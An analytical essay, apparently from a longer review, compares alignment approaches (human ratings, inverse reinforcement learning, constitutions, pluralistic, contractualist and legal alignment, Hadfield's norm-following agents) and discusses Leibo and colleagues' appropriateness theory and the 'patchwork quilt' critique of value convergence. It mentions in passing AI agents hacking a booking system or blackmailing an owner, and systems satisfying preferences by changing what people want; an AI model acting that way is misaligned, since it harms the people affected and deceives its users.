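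These objections are fair against a short list of principles, but they don't rule out a better document. If a developer added the sentence "Follow local customs unless they cause harm", the constitution would have nearly the same target as Hadfield's view. The agent would still have to find out what the local customs are, and no general document can do that for it. A constitution can also guide a system after training. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that some systems retrieve their specifications and reason about them before they respond.

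Pluralistic alignment aims to represent the variety of people's values instead of averaging them, for example by collecting judgments from demographically diverse groups. Wynn and colleagues object that this captures differences between people but still treats each person's values as fixed over time. Developers could partly address that objection by repeating their surveys. The harder problem is deciding how the model should act. It may accurately describe how residents and visitors view the custom, but it still has to either book the slot or leave it.

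Someone must also decide whose judgments to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice certain insults to a minority, a model trained on the majority's ratings will miss them too. They suggest giving priority to the people most directly affected. In the laboratory, these would be the residents waiting for the instrument and the visitors with little time left.

### Roles, agreements and reasons

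Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, look for the values behind a request, and respect other people's interests. An agent that met this ideal would have a reason to think about the residents, though it would still need to learn what they expect.

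Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a contractualist approach, which looks for rules that the people affected could agree on, or that none of them could reasonably reject. Where no actual agreement exists, an agent could work out what they would agree to. In the laboratory, residents might point out that they maintain the instrument, and the chemist might answer that a visit lasts only two weeks. They might settle on one guaranteed slot a week for each visitor. Under that rule the agent could book at ten, although the residents would still object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent could therefore act differently from Hadfield's even if both knew the same facts.

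Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see practical advantages in such agreements. An agent that complies with a limited set of constraints needs far less information than one that must infer everybody's preferences. Self-interested developers also have more reason to accept rules that benefit them all than to build a machine that serves humanity impartially. When people cannot agree and the agent's actions hardly affect outsiders, each group can run its own agent, although that doesn't help with the spectrometer because there is only one.

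Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the approach from AI systems to the institutions that deploy them. Their main example is a social media user's wish for connection, which becomes daily active users in a platform's metrics and quarterly revenue in the market. An AI system that served the company perfectly would still fail the user. They propose "thick models of value", which record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values and practices, so that the value is preserved as it passes from one institution to the next.

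One method they cite corrects the mistake that inverse reinforcement learning made in the laboratory. The method attributes behaviour to a norm when many people behave alike and their individual desires don't explain it. If each visitor would wait until five half the time without a custom, ten in a row would all wait only about once in a thousand times, so an agent that saw this happen should suspect a rule.

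Edelman and colleagues also want normatively competent agents, which makes their approach the closest to Hadfield's. But they want agents to ask both whether people enforce a norm and whether it serves its purpose. For example, an AI moderator with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. It should recognize that this use of the rule is hard to justify to them.

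They concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Their most developed example is a process for deciding how ChatGPT should handle difficult requests. People discussed their values with a language model, then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the participants would enforce the result on anyone.

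### Laws

Kolt and colleagues, who include Hadfield, propose using law in three ways: as a source of rules for AI systems to obey, a source of methods for interpreting rules, and a model for relationships of trust, such as the one between employer and employee. In the simplest version, an agent complies with the laws that would apply to a human in its place. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who advocate "law-following AI", would also change the law to impose duties on AI systems directly.

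Law has advantages over a developer's constitution because legislatures and courts have public authority to settle disagreements, and they revise the rules without the developer having to act. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell list law-following AI among the approaches that assume democratic values can be encoded as static parameters, but that description doesn't fit an agent that looks up the current law. A developer must still decide which country's law applies, since the user, the servers, the developer and the people affected may all be in different places.

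No law forbids the chemist's agent to book the slot. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", and the laboratory's custom goes well beyond it. Legal methods are more useful here than legal rules. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues that researchers have treated law as an umpire that penalizes AI systems and have neglected its potential as a coach. In Boeglin's example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when a room costs $1,000 because of the Indianapolis 500. An equally good hotel in the next city is much cheaper. Contract law has long-established methods for interpreting such instructions in light of implied terms, past dealings and common practice.

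On this reading, "book the spectrometer" means booking it on the terms that apply to visitors, and the agent should find out what those terms are. This is close to how Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why a worker walks around the vase. But in Boeglin's account the agent's main duty is to its user. The law would stop it from hacking the hotel's booking system or blackmailing the owner, but not from being rude to other guests. In the laboratory example, legal alignment would therefore protect the chemist from embarrassment more than it would protect the residents' place in the queue.

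The table compares the approaches in their usual forms.

| Approach | Target | Data | When the system judges | Disagreement and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Raters' standard of a good answer | Comparisons of answers | Mostly in training | Pools the ratings; needs retraining |
| Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games | One person's goals | That person's actions and answers | In training, or while acting in an assistance game | Usually assumes one person with fixed goals |
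| Constitutions and specifications | The developer's principles | A text and judgments based on it | In training, sometimes also while acting | The developer ranks and rewrites principles |
| Pluralistic alignment | Many people's values | Ratings and surveys from varied groups | Mostly in training | Represents disagreement; needs new surveys |
| Role-based and contractualist approaches | Standards that those affected could accept | Deliberation and simulated bargaining | Both | Negotiation, real or imagined |
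| Full-stack alignment | Values and norms together with their reasons | Interviews and observed practices | Both | Tests whether a change is an improvement |
| Legal alignment | Laws and legal methods | Statutes and cases | Both | Courts and legislatures decide |
| Hadfield's view | What the group classifies as acceptable | Sanctions and institutions' rulings | Mainly while acting | Institutions decide; the agent keeps watching |

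### The case for preferences

A defender of preference learning can reply that norms are just more data about what people want. People follow some norms for convenience and others because they care about them, as a feminist cares about equality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function can include both motives. If the chemist knew about the custom, they would probably prefer to wait, so an agent that aimed to satisfy the chemist's informed preferences would wait too. The formal model in the Knight essay supports this reply because its agent also maximizes a reward and treats expected sanctions like any other loss.

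The mathematics of preferences can therefore express norm-following. But to know what an informed chemist would want, the agent has to predict how the residents will react, which requires normative competence. And if the chemist is leaving for good after tomorrow and doesn't mind annoying anyone, an agent that served only the chemist's preferences would take the slot, whereas a compliant agent would still wait.

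Another reply is that a capable model could read the custom in the group chat without any new theory. The evidence is mixed, since leading models did much better with simulated group chats than with the made-up rules of *NormGym*. Wynn and colleagues argue that the gap is not due only to insufficient prompting or scale, but they tested mostly small models, so they can't rule scale out. In her talk, Hadfield called it an open question whether models need a special mechanism for attending to punishment. The reply may well be right as a matter of engineering, but it wouldn't show that preferences were the right target, because a model that read the custom in the chat and acted on it would be doing what Hadfield asks for.

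The most serious objection to learning norms without preferences is that it gives no way to judge a norm bad. If women customarily had to book last, an agent that only predicted sanctions would have no grounds to object, whereas a record of what people want would at least show that some were losing out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that many norms are oppressive, but point out that preferences have a similar weakness because people adapt their wants to what they can get. A woman who always had to book last might stop wanting morning slots. Both approaches need some further standard, such as whether the rule can be justified to everyone it affects. Hadfield leaves that question to people and their institutions.

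Norms also shape preferences in less sinister ways, and AI systems can too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences may succeed by changing what people want. This is a good objection to preference learning, but a version of it also applies to Hadfield's view. If every visitor's agent took slots as soon as the calendar opened, the residents might give up complaining. The agents would then be complying with the group's norms, but only because they had helped destroy the norm they were breaking.

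### Which differences are real

Several of the contrasts in this debate are mostly differences in how the approaches are described. Raters already apply norms when they judge answers, a reward function can include sanctions, and a constitution can require respect for custom. The contrast between judging in training and judging while acting is one of degree, because some models consult their specifications while they work, and Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell object only to relying entirely on what a model learned in training.

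A system that learns what people want can act differently from one that learns what they will enforce. Suppose the laboratory has five residents and seven visitors. Residents would most like a new visitor's agent to wait, then to ask for an exception, and least of all to book now. Visitors have the opposite order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that training on several people's pooled ratings is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. With two points for first place and one for second, booking now gets 14 points, asking gets 12 and waiting gets 10. An agent that followed the total would book now and get the chemist in trouble with the residents. Even the visitors might not take the chemist's side, since they depend on the residents' help. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, too, people help to enforce a scheme that departs from their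 own standards in places, provided it matches them closely enough to leave them better off than without it.

A defender of preference learning could answer that the developers asked the wrong question. If they had asked all twelve people what the residents would object to, all twelve would have answered correctly. This is true, so surveys and ratings can teach a model about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example, in which most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. A developer who asked the same users whether a model should do so, all things considered, might get a different answer. But what a model learns from a survey could become outdated. If the residents relaxed the custom next month, an agent that had learned it this way would need some way to notice.

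The approaches also differ on what an agent should do when most people dislike a rule that the group still enforces. An agent that added up preferences would ignore the custom as soon as the visitors outnumbered the residents. Hadfield's agent would follow it until the laboratory changed it, though it could tell the chemist whom to ask to change it. A contractualist agent would consider the residents' reasons. If their only reason was that they had always gone first, it might book the slot at ten, while Hadfield's agent would wait until five.

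## Appropriateness theory: conduct without a utility function

The formal agent in the Knight essay follows norms because sanctions lower its reward. Joel Leibo's group at Google DeepMind, which helped build the foraging game, now thinks that people follow norms without maximizing anything. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people act much as a language model writes, by continuing a pattern that memory and the situation suggest. The paper defines appropriate conduct as conduct that fits the conventions and norms of its context.

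The 2024 paper is very long. It also covers friendship, chatbots and government, and argues against giving AI any single objective. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reworked it into a shorter paper on human behaviour, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. This version leaves out the advice on AI and argues mainly against rational-choice theory, in which people pick the action they expect to bring the most utility, a single number for how good an outcome is for them.

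### One decision, step by step

The model of a person has three parts. The pattern-completion network *p* is a language model, and stands for everything the person has absorbed from their culture. The memory *M* stores records of what has happened to them. The global workspace, a term from brain science, holds whatever the person has in mind at the moment, as a sequence

(*o*, *z*₁, …, *z*_K, *a*).

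Here *o* is what the person observes, *a* is what they do, and each *z* is a thought, memory or goal that comes to mind in between. A *z* can come from *M*, which returns the record most similar to a query, or from *p*, which answers a question about everything in the workspace so far. All of it is written in ordinary sentences.

Leibo and colleagues follow a person called Alice through one choice.

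1. Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. This is *o*.
2. The observation serves as a query, and memory returns "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples". These become *z*₁ and *z*₂.
3. The model adds the question of what Alice does next, and *p* continues the text. The likeliest continuation is that Alice eats the apple, so she does.
4. The whole sequence goes into memory, where it can affect later choices.

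The network gives each continuation a probability, which estimates how likely Alice is to act that way, not how good the result would be for her. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would probably have a stronger effect, and would come to mind much more often. If there were a plate on the table instead of a banana, Alice wouldn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because *p* already contains that knowledge.

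People can work through other questions before they act. Leibo and colleagues give most weight to three from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Leibo and colleagues don't claim that people literally ask themselves these questions. For example, a visiting chemist who had seen other visitors wait until five to book the spectrometer could wait too, without predicting what the residents would do if the chemist booked earlier.

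### Conventions, sanctions and norms

Leibo and colleagues use the philosopher Ruth Millikan's definition of a convention, which is behaviour that people reproduce mainly because of the weight of precedent. A fishing knot that people copy because it holds better than others is therefore not a convention. They turn the definition into a thought experiment. Suppose Alice says "hello" when she answers the phone, and someone replaces every "hello" in her memory with "duck duck duck". She is sensitive to convention if this makes her more likely to say "duck duck duck", and if the likelihood rises with the share of memories replaced.

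A sanction is information from other people that conveys approval or disapproval and so changes what someone is likely to do. Suppose *p* gives Alice a 60% chance of lighting a cigarette indoors and a 40% chance of going outside. If a frown changes these to 30% and 70%, the frown is a sanction. A story about someone else being frowned at is also a sanction if it changes what Alice is likely to do. This definition is broader than Hadfield's, which requires a penalty. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully doesn't penalize the prime minister, but it changes what the friend expects of people in that job.

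Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning among people who are mostly strangers encourages it or discourages the alternative. Smoking outside, for example, is a norm if people generally disapprove of smoking indoors, largely because others disapprove of it.

By this definition, the laboratory's booking custom is hardly a norm, since only twelve people share it. The 2024 paper treats conduct among friends and family separately, because it depends on their history together and one person can do a lot to change it. Offices and laboratories fall somewhere between the two. This gap is awkward for a theory with applications to AI, because an agent is likely to encounter unfamiliar rules in such places.

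### Explicit and implicit norms

People can state an explicit norm as a rule, such as a law or a proverb. They follow and enforce an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state it precisely. In the theory, a newly learned explicit norm is stored in memory and affects conduct only when it comes to mind. Implicit norms are stored in the settings of the network *p*, so they affect conduct without coming to mind.

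Repetition can move a rule from memory into the network, a process that Leibo and colleagues call consolidation. If Alice lost her memories, she would stop following a rule she had learned this morning but keep following one she had practised for years. The 2024 paper compares this with patients who have damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. They keep old knowledge but cannot store anything new for long.

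The same machinery can produce both quick and careful thinking. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The quick continuation is that the ball costs 10 cents. Setting up two equations takes a longer chain of continuations and gives the right answer, 5 cents. Someone who has to rehearse a string of digits at the same time keeps losing track of the longer chain. By the same reasoning, a distracted person would forget a new office rule but still stand at a normal distance from colleagues. Longer chains can also make people more biased. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were good with numbers could be worse at reading data on gun control that contradicted their politics. Leibo and colleagues suggest that skill with numbers makes it easier to explain such data away.

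The distinction conflates whether people can state a norm with where they store it. Any experienced driver can state which side of the road to use, but no longer has to recall the rule to follow it, so the rule must be in the network.

### Five facts about norms

Leibo and colleagues set out to explain five facts about norms.

| Fact | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Loud talk is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema | The situation and the person's role are in the workspace and affect what comes next |
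| Their content is largely arbitrary | Russian dissenters accepted persecution over whether to cross themselves with two fingers or three | Precedent can sustain almost any pattern of sanctioning |
| People follow them automatically | People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it | The usual behaviour is a short, very likely continuation |
| They can change quickly | Attitudes in US states shifted after gay marriage became legal there | Each person who switches adds a precedent for the next |
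| Sanctions support them | Someone in a bar tells off an acquaintance for using a slur | A norm is by definition something that sanctions support |

The account of automatic behaviour is good, and it fits ordinary life better than Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which buyers compare the value of all their future deliveries before they join a boycott. The account of change covers both norms that last for decades and norms that collapse in a year, but it doesn't predict which will last. The last fact is true by definition, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, so explaining it doesn't count in the theory's favour. Boyd and Richerson had already shown, in a model with payoffs, that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour.

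### Where tastes come from

Rational-choice models usually take preferences as given and predict behaviour from them. Leibo and colleagues want a theory in which preferences are endogenous, meaning the model itself produces them.

The 2024 paper uses taste in music as an example. A child hears rock at home, later goes to rock concerts with friends, and rarely hears classical music. When the question "What kind of person am I?" comes up, the network summarizes these memories as "I am the kind of person who likes rock music". That summary makes rock the likely answer to the question of what to listen to, and listening adds more memories of the same kind. So behaviour leads to a preference, which leads to more of the behaviour. The paper also quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's moral example that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

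This is a good reason to doubt methods that infer a fixed reward function from behaviour. If someone chooses rock one year and electronic music the next, inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form has to treat one choice as a mistake or look for a hidden reason, when the person may simply have changed.

Preferences can also be circular. In one of the 2024 examples, a holidaymaker's wish for rest favours the beach over the mountains, a taste for adventure favours the mountains over a foreign city, and curiosity favours the city over the beach. No single utility function *u* can describe this, because it would need *u*(beach) > *u*(mountains) > *u*(city) > *u*(beach). In the theory, the cycle arises because each pair of options brings a different side of the person to mind. A rational-choice theorist could let utility vary with the options on offer, but would then have to specify many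 more numbers.

Biology has a much smaller place in the account. Leibo wrote on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, that in the theory "personal values are caused by social conventions, norms, and institutions". A reader wanted to add biology to the list, citing fetal alcohol syndrome, which results from exposure to alcohol before birth. The syndrome can make people unusually ill-tempered, although no society has a norm that they should be angrier. Leibo accepted the link and said it wasn't clear how the theory could model it. He added that rational-actor theory has the same problem, that all theories are wrong in some ways, and that the only way to judge them is by whether they are useful.

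That is a fair answer about a particular medical condition, especially if the purpose is to predict how strangers behave in a cinema. It is less convincing about tastes, because the theory's account of where tastes come from is supposed to be one of its main advantages. Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, gave 9,169 Swedish twins a questionnaire about the pleasure they get from music. The correlation between twins' scores was 0.55 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share about half of the genetic differences between people, so if only genes made twins alike, their correlation should be about half that of identical twins, and it was slightly less. Bignardi and colleagues attributed 54% of the variation to genes and the rest to individual experience and measurement error.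 The rock fan's story begins in the family home, but their final model gave no role to growing up in the same home.

The study measured how much people enjoy music, not whether they prefer rock, and the twins were between 37 and 64, so the influence of home may have faded. Genes may also work partly through experience, as when a child who enjoys music asks to go to concerts. Even so, much of the difference between people seems to come from something other than precedent and sanctions. The same problem arises with Alice's apples, because twin studies of children aged three to five attribute about half of the variation in liking for fruit to genes, according to *A Brief Review of Genetic Approaches to the Study of Food Preferences*.

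The theory can accommodate such findings. Leibo and colleagues (2024) say that preferences come mostly, but not only, from social influences, and they mention the pain of touching a hot coal as an exception. A modeller could also add "Alice has always been short-tempered" to Alice's memory. But the modeller would then be specifying a disposition by hand, which Leibo and colleagues object to in rational-choice models.

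### Rationality as a norm

The 2026 paper treats rational choice as a norm of particular communities. People can decide by listing their options, working out the consequences of each and choosing the one with the highest expected value. In the theory, this is another sequence of questions they have learned to use where others expect it. Economics papers that violate the axioms of expected utility get rejected, and managers who cannot produce a cost-benefit analysis get into trouble. With enough practice, the procedure becomes automatic.

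Leibo and colleagues support this with a study of bow makers among the Hadza. The bows work well enough to provide most of the meat in the Hadza diet. Yet expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in their designs, and most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". So people can make excellent tools without working out the consequences of each choice. The makers may still be maximizing something, though, because copying successful elders is a sensible policy for someone who would go hungry if an experiment failed.

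The theory also has to explain why some standards of reasoning spread. If an engineering school approved of bad arithmetic, bridges built with it would still collapse. Leibo and colleagues accept that successful prediction or achieving a goal can reinforce a standard of reasoning, particularly in communities such as science that check their ideas against the physical world. This is plausible, but it means that the survival of a way of thinking depends partly on success as well as on precedent and approval, and rational-choice theory starts from that kind of success.

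### Where it departs from the earlier models

Raphael Köster is an author of both appropriateness papers. Even so, the 2026 paper lists the foraging game among the rational-choice models its theory is meant to replace, along with Hadfield and Weingast's model and the agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained on public punishments.

| | Hadfield and Weingast | Foraging game | Appropriateness theory |
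|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Selfish planners who know the payoffs | Networks with no knowledge | Adults who have absorbed a culture |
| Why people sanction | To keep a scheme that protects them | A correct hit earns 15 points | People like them do so in such situations |
| What a sanction does | Cuts the offender's profit | Takes 35 points from the offender | Changes what the offender and onlookers are likely to do |
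| Source of preferences | The modeller | The modeller | Culture and experience |

The two camps still agree that norms depend on enforcement by people who weren't harmed by the violation, that these enforcers need a shared classification of conduct, and that the content of norms can be arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues cite Hadfield and Weingast on the need for a shared classification, and for the point that institutions have procedures for changing explicit norms such as laws.

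The two theories should give different predictions about when enforcement stops. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, Ben stops joining boycotts once the guild's scheme no longer serves him well enough, whereas in the appropriateness theory he would probably go on boycotting for as long as he remembered buyers like him doing so. One missed boycott ends cooperation in Hadfield and Weingast's proof, but in the appropriateness theory, if Ben remembers 50 boycotts without an exception, one lapse still leaves 98% of the precedents in favour of boycotting.

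Some evidence favours Leibo and colleagues, since many of the punishers in Zurich and most of Gächter and colleagues' rule-followers accepted a loss with nothing to gain. But a rational-choice theorist can explain the same results by adding a taste for punishing or for following rules to the utility function.

### The argument from simplicity

In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues conceded that both kinds of theory are general enough to fit all the facts. They based their case on parsimony, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts. The 2026 version keeps this argument and adds that pattern completion explains a much wider range of social phenomena.

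Rational choice, they argue, needs both a mechanism that maximizes and a utility function for every context, whereas their theory needs only pattern completion. They argue that pattern completion can also produce maximizing behavior. If the goal of maximizing quarterly profits is in the workspace, a network trained on enough business writing will continue with the steps a profit-maximizer would take. They compare reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy's astronomy needed to fit the planets' movements.

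The argument compares theories by their number of mechanisms, but comparing them by their number of parameters gives a different answer. Hadfield and Weingast's threshold for joining a boycott depends on four numbers and can be checked by hand, while even a small language model has billions of parameters. Leibo and colleagues reply that a reward-based theory of realistic people would also need a network to supply common sense. That is true of a simulated town full of people with jobs and families, but Hadfield and Weingast's explanation of why a boycott can hold doesn't need such a network.

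A modeller who uses pattern completion also makes many choices, including which language model to use, which memories to supply and which questions to ask. These choices affect the results, as the description of the user did in Klingborg and colleagues' experiment. In Alice's case, "Alice likes to eat apples" serves the same purpose as a utility function. The 2024 paper also assumes that the network's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". The theory therefore moves much of what rational-choice models leave unexplained into the training text, where it is harder to inspect.

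The training text also contains the culture that the theory is meant to explain, including countless accounts of people obeying rules, breaking them and being told off. If a simulated village of language models trained on this text maintains its norms, that shows how people who already have norms might maintain them. Leibo and colleagues accept that their approach explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it. Hadfield and Weingast asked how order could arise among people with no concern for one another, so the two theories hardly compete on that question.

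Giving up rewards also leaves the theory without a clear role for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that neuroscientists have long linked to reward-based learning. The 2024 paper acknowledges that pattern completion does not immediately suggest one, and the 2026 version doesn't discuss the matter.

### What could count against the theory

If a network can imitate a utility-maximizer whenever the workspace contains a goal, choices that fit rational-choice theory can't refute pattern completion. Pattern completion can also accommodate choices that don't fit rational-choice theory, since the person may have been answering a different question. The 2024 paper adds that when someone fails to maximize, either the network was too weak or the chain of reasoning went wrong. Rational-choice theory is just as flexible if the modeller can put anything into the utility function. Parsimony is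 a weak reason to choose between two theories that rule out so little, and Leibo's test of usefulness would require one of them to predict something the other gets wrong.

Experiments could test two conjectures in the 2026 paper. The first is that populations with established norms will tend to keep them, and the second is that newcomers will adopt the norms they find by observing sanctions. Wynn and colleagues tested something close to the second. Their memory-only newcomer had roughly the same parts as Leibo and colleagues' model of a person, yet it almost never adopted the group's rule.

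The newcomers with normative modules also copied habits that nobody enforced, as one would expect of an actor that follows precedent and attends too little to sanctions. If children copy more selectively, as Wynn and colleagues argue, then people can separate rules from habits in a way these models could not, and the comparison between a person and a language model omits something that matters for learning norms.

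Leibo and colleagues could reasonably object that no culture had prepared the newcomer for such rules, and that a group of three is not a society of strangers. These objections would be harder to make if the strongest models still copied everyone's quirks in a large group with realistic rules, while people in the same position did not.

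## Alignment without a single objective

Most approaches to alignment look for one standard of good conduct to give an AI system, even if that standard is hard to state. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop looking. The title draws on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing together a large quilt than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. Each patch represents a community with its own norms, and the stitches are the conventions and institutions that connect it to the others.

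The argument has four steps.

1. Much work on alignment assumes that ideally rational people would end up agreeing on one ethics.
2. This assumption is optional, and there is good reason to doubt it.
3. Conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together by managing disagreements that last.
4. Developers should therefore build AI systems to suit many contexts, instead of aligning them all with one set of values.

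The paper builds on the theory of appropriateness, but a reader can accept these four steps without believing that people decide by completing patterns.

### Whether alignment research assumes agreement

Leibo and colleagues call the assumption in the first step the axiom of rational convergence. The axiom is that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They link it to what the blogger Scott Alexander called mistake theory, the view that disagreement about values is a sign that somebody has made an error. They prefer a version of conflict theory, in which many disagreements are real clashes between interests and ways of life.

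Their main example is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent machine should aim at. It suggested that the machine should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolation applies the same idea to harder cases. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become a person who hates nobody, his extrapolated volition would be to leave Steve alone.

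The machine would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. Yudkowsky thought that a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gave no formula, but if influence were numbers multiplied by strength, the 10% would have to care six times as much to balance the 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, it would leave the options open.

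Leibo and colleagues also posted their argument on LessWrong, where one reader objected that it misdescribed coherent extrapolated volition. The reader wrote that people can have different values without anyone being irrational, and that coherent extrapolated volition acts only where those values agree. Yudkowsky's essay largely supports the reader. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand unifying theory of morality to discover, and he did not mind if extrapolation had several acceptable endpoints. However, he also considered letting a sufficiently strong agreement rewrite the whole procedure, without compromise, which would give dissenters less protection.

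Leibo replied that nobody can measure coherence from outside every culture. When AI safety researchers talk about acting where human values agree, he argued, they mean agreement as they understand and measure it. To somebody from another culture, acting on that measurement would look just like imposing agreement. He added that the abstract idea may escape this problem, but every working version would have it. Yudkowsky had conceded a similar point, that programmers who leave the decision to humanity still have to choose how humanity decides. Leibo's reply is a good objection to building such a machine, but it does not show that the people who favour one expect everybody to agree.

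Another reader objected that most people in the field believe any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so they have little reason to expect clever reasoning to produce shared values. This is also fair, but humans have so much in common that they might converge even if machines in general would not.

Some people hold the assumption. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about the long-term future, discusses the idea that under the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this.

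The way developers build models can also introduce a single standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for relying on rational-choice theory, which presumes a correct answer to what people should do. It quotes a complaint by Poddar and colleagues that training on human feedback typically treats all users as if they shared the same values. This training practice is a better target for criticism than Yudkowsky's proposal. A company that trains one model on everyone's pooled ratings gives all its users the same standard, even if nobody at the company expects them to agree. So the first premise describes common training methods more accurately than it describes what researchers believe.

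### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace that assumption and get a different but equally consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a theory of AI safety can similarly do without convergence. The comparison explains why the axiom is optional, but we would need evidence to know whether real people would converge.

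Their evidence is that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Christians and Buddhists, for example, still disagree about whether each person has a soul. This evidence cannot refute the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that nobody has observed. But AI systems have to work among people as they are, so lasting disagreement under ordinary conditions is reason enough for developers to plan for it.

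Forethought gives reasons to doubt that people would come to agree, even under nearly ideal conditions. People with very different outlooks agree today on the value of health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they will have to choose between ultimate aims. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people walking in different directions from the same spot get further apart. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning, but people who started from different values might still reach different conclusions.

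The LessWrong post *CEV*, subtitled "coherence versus extrapolation", argues that under Yudkowsky's proposal, the further a machine extrapolates, the less agreement it may find, because people are much more alike in everyday decisions than in large-scale ones. For example, knowing that somebody is a fundamentalist Christian or a committed Marxist tells you little about whether they are polite.

These are strong reasons to doubt convergence, but they don't favour the patchwork view in particular. Forethought assumes that some futures really are far better than others, and hopes that people who disagree can reach a good one through trade and compromise. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) is more cautious. It argues that the rational response to moral disagreement is to be uncertain about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer.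 Given that uncertainty, a developer can't fully justify any values it might choose, and democratic procedures are one way people have tried to fill this gap. A developer could accept all of this and still believe in moral truth.

Leibo and colleagues go further and do not assume that people will come to agree on any kind of question, even factual ones, because standards of evidence are also norms and vary between groups. Yet they distinguish disagreements that better information could resolve from clashes between incompatible values. Their argument depends only on the clashes between values, and it would be easier to accept without the broader doubt about whether people will agree on facts.

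### Thick and thin morality

The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished thick morality from thin morality. Thick morality is a particular community's detailed system of duties, virtues and ideas of honour or piety, which loses much of its meaning in translation. Thin morality consists of abstract principles that people in many cultures could accept, such as preventing harm or being fair.

Leibo and colleagues think that giving an AI system only the thin principles would fail, because applying a thin principle takes thick judgments. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to divide a $900 bonus fairly among three workers who put in 10, 20 and 60 hours. The agent could pay each of them $300, or pay them $100, $200 and $600 in proportion to their hours. It could also give the most to the worker with the largest family or the most seniority. Each of these divisions is considered fair somewhere.

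They also argue that people cannot tell from inside their own culture whether a rule is thin or thick, or whether it is important or silly. A parent may scold a child as much for eating with the wrong hand as for hitting a sibling, and both rules may come to feel equally obvious to the child. If they are right, safety researchers who try to list universal values will probably include some of their own customs by mistake.

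This claim is weaker than it may sound. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that concern about harm and equality develops in children everywhere, which would give people some way to sort their rules. Leibo and colleagues say, without elaborating, that later cross-cultural research has refuted him. Even if people can't sort their rules by introspection, they can learn from others. A nutritionist, for example, can explain why adding ash to maize is useful even if the cooks who do it cannot. So the difficulty of telling rules apart is a good reason for developers to be humble about their list of values, but it does not show that nobody can improve the list.

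### How societies live with disagreement

Leibo and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a legislature whose parties disagree about almost everything. Its members can still debate, compromise and pass laws, because they follow the same rules of procedure. People may follow such rules for different reasons. Some consider the process legitimate, as when the losing side accepts a judge's ruling. Others comply out of habit, because the system benefits them, or because the state forces them to, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation.

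Hadfield and Weingast's model supports this premise, since Ann and Ben enforce the guild's scheme despite their different standards. But the scheme has to cover enough of what each of them objects to, so the model does not show that an institution can unite people whose standards have nothing in common. In the pooled analysis of punishment experiments, the threat of punishment worked better in trusting societies, so courts and legislatures probably depend on some shared attitudes even as they manage differences.

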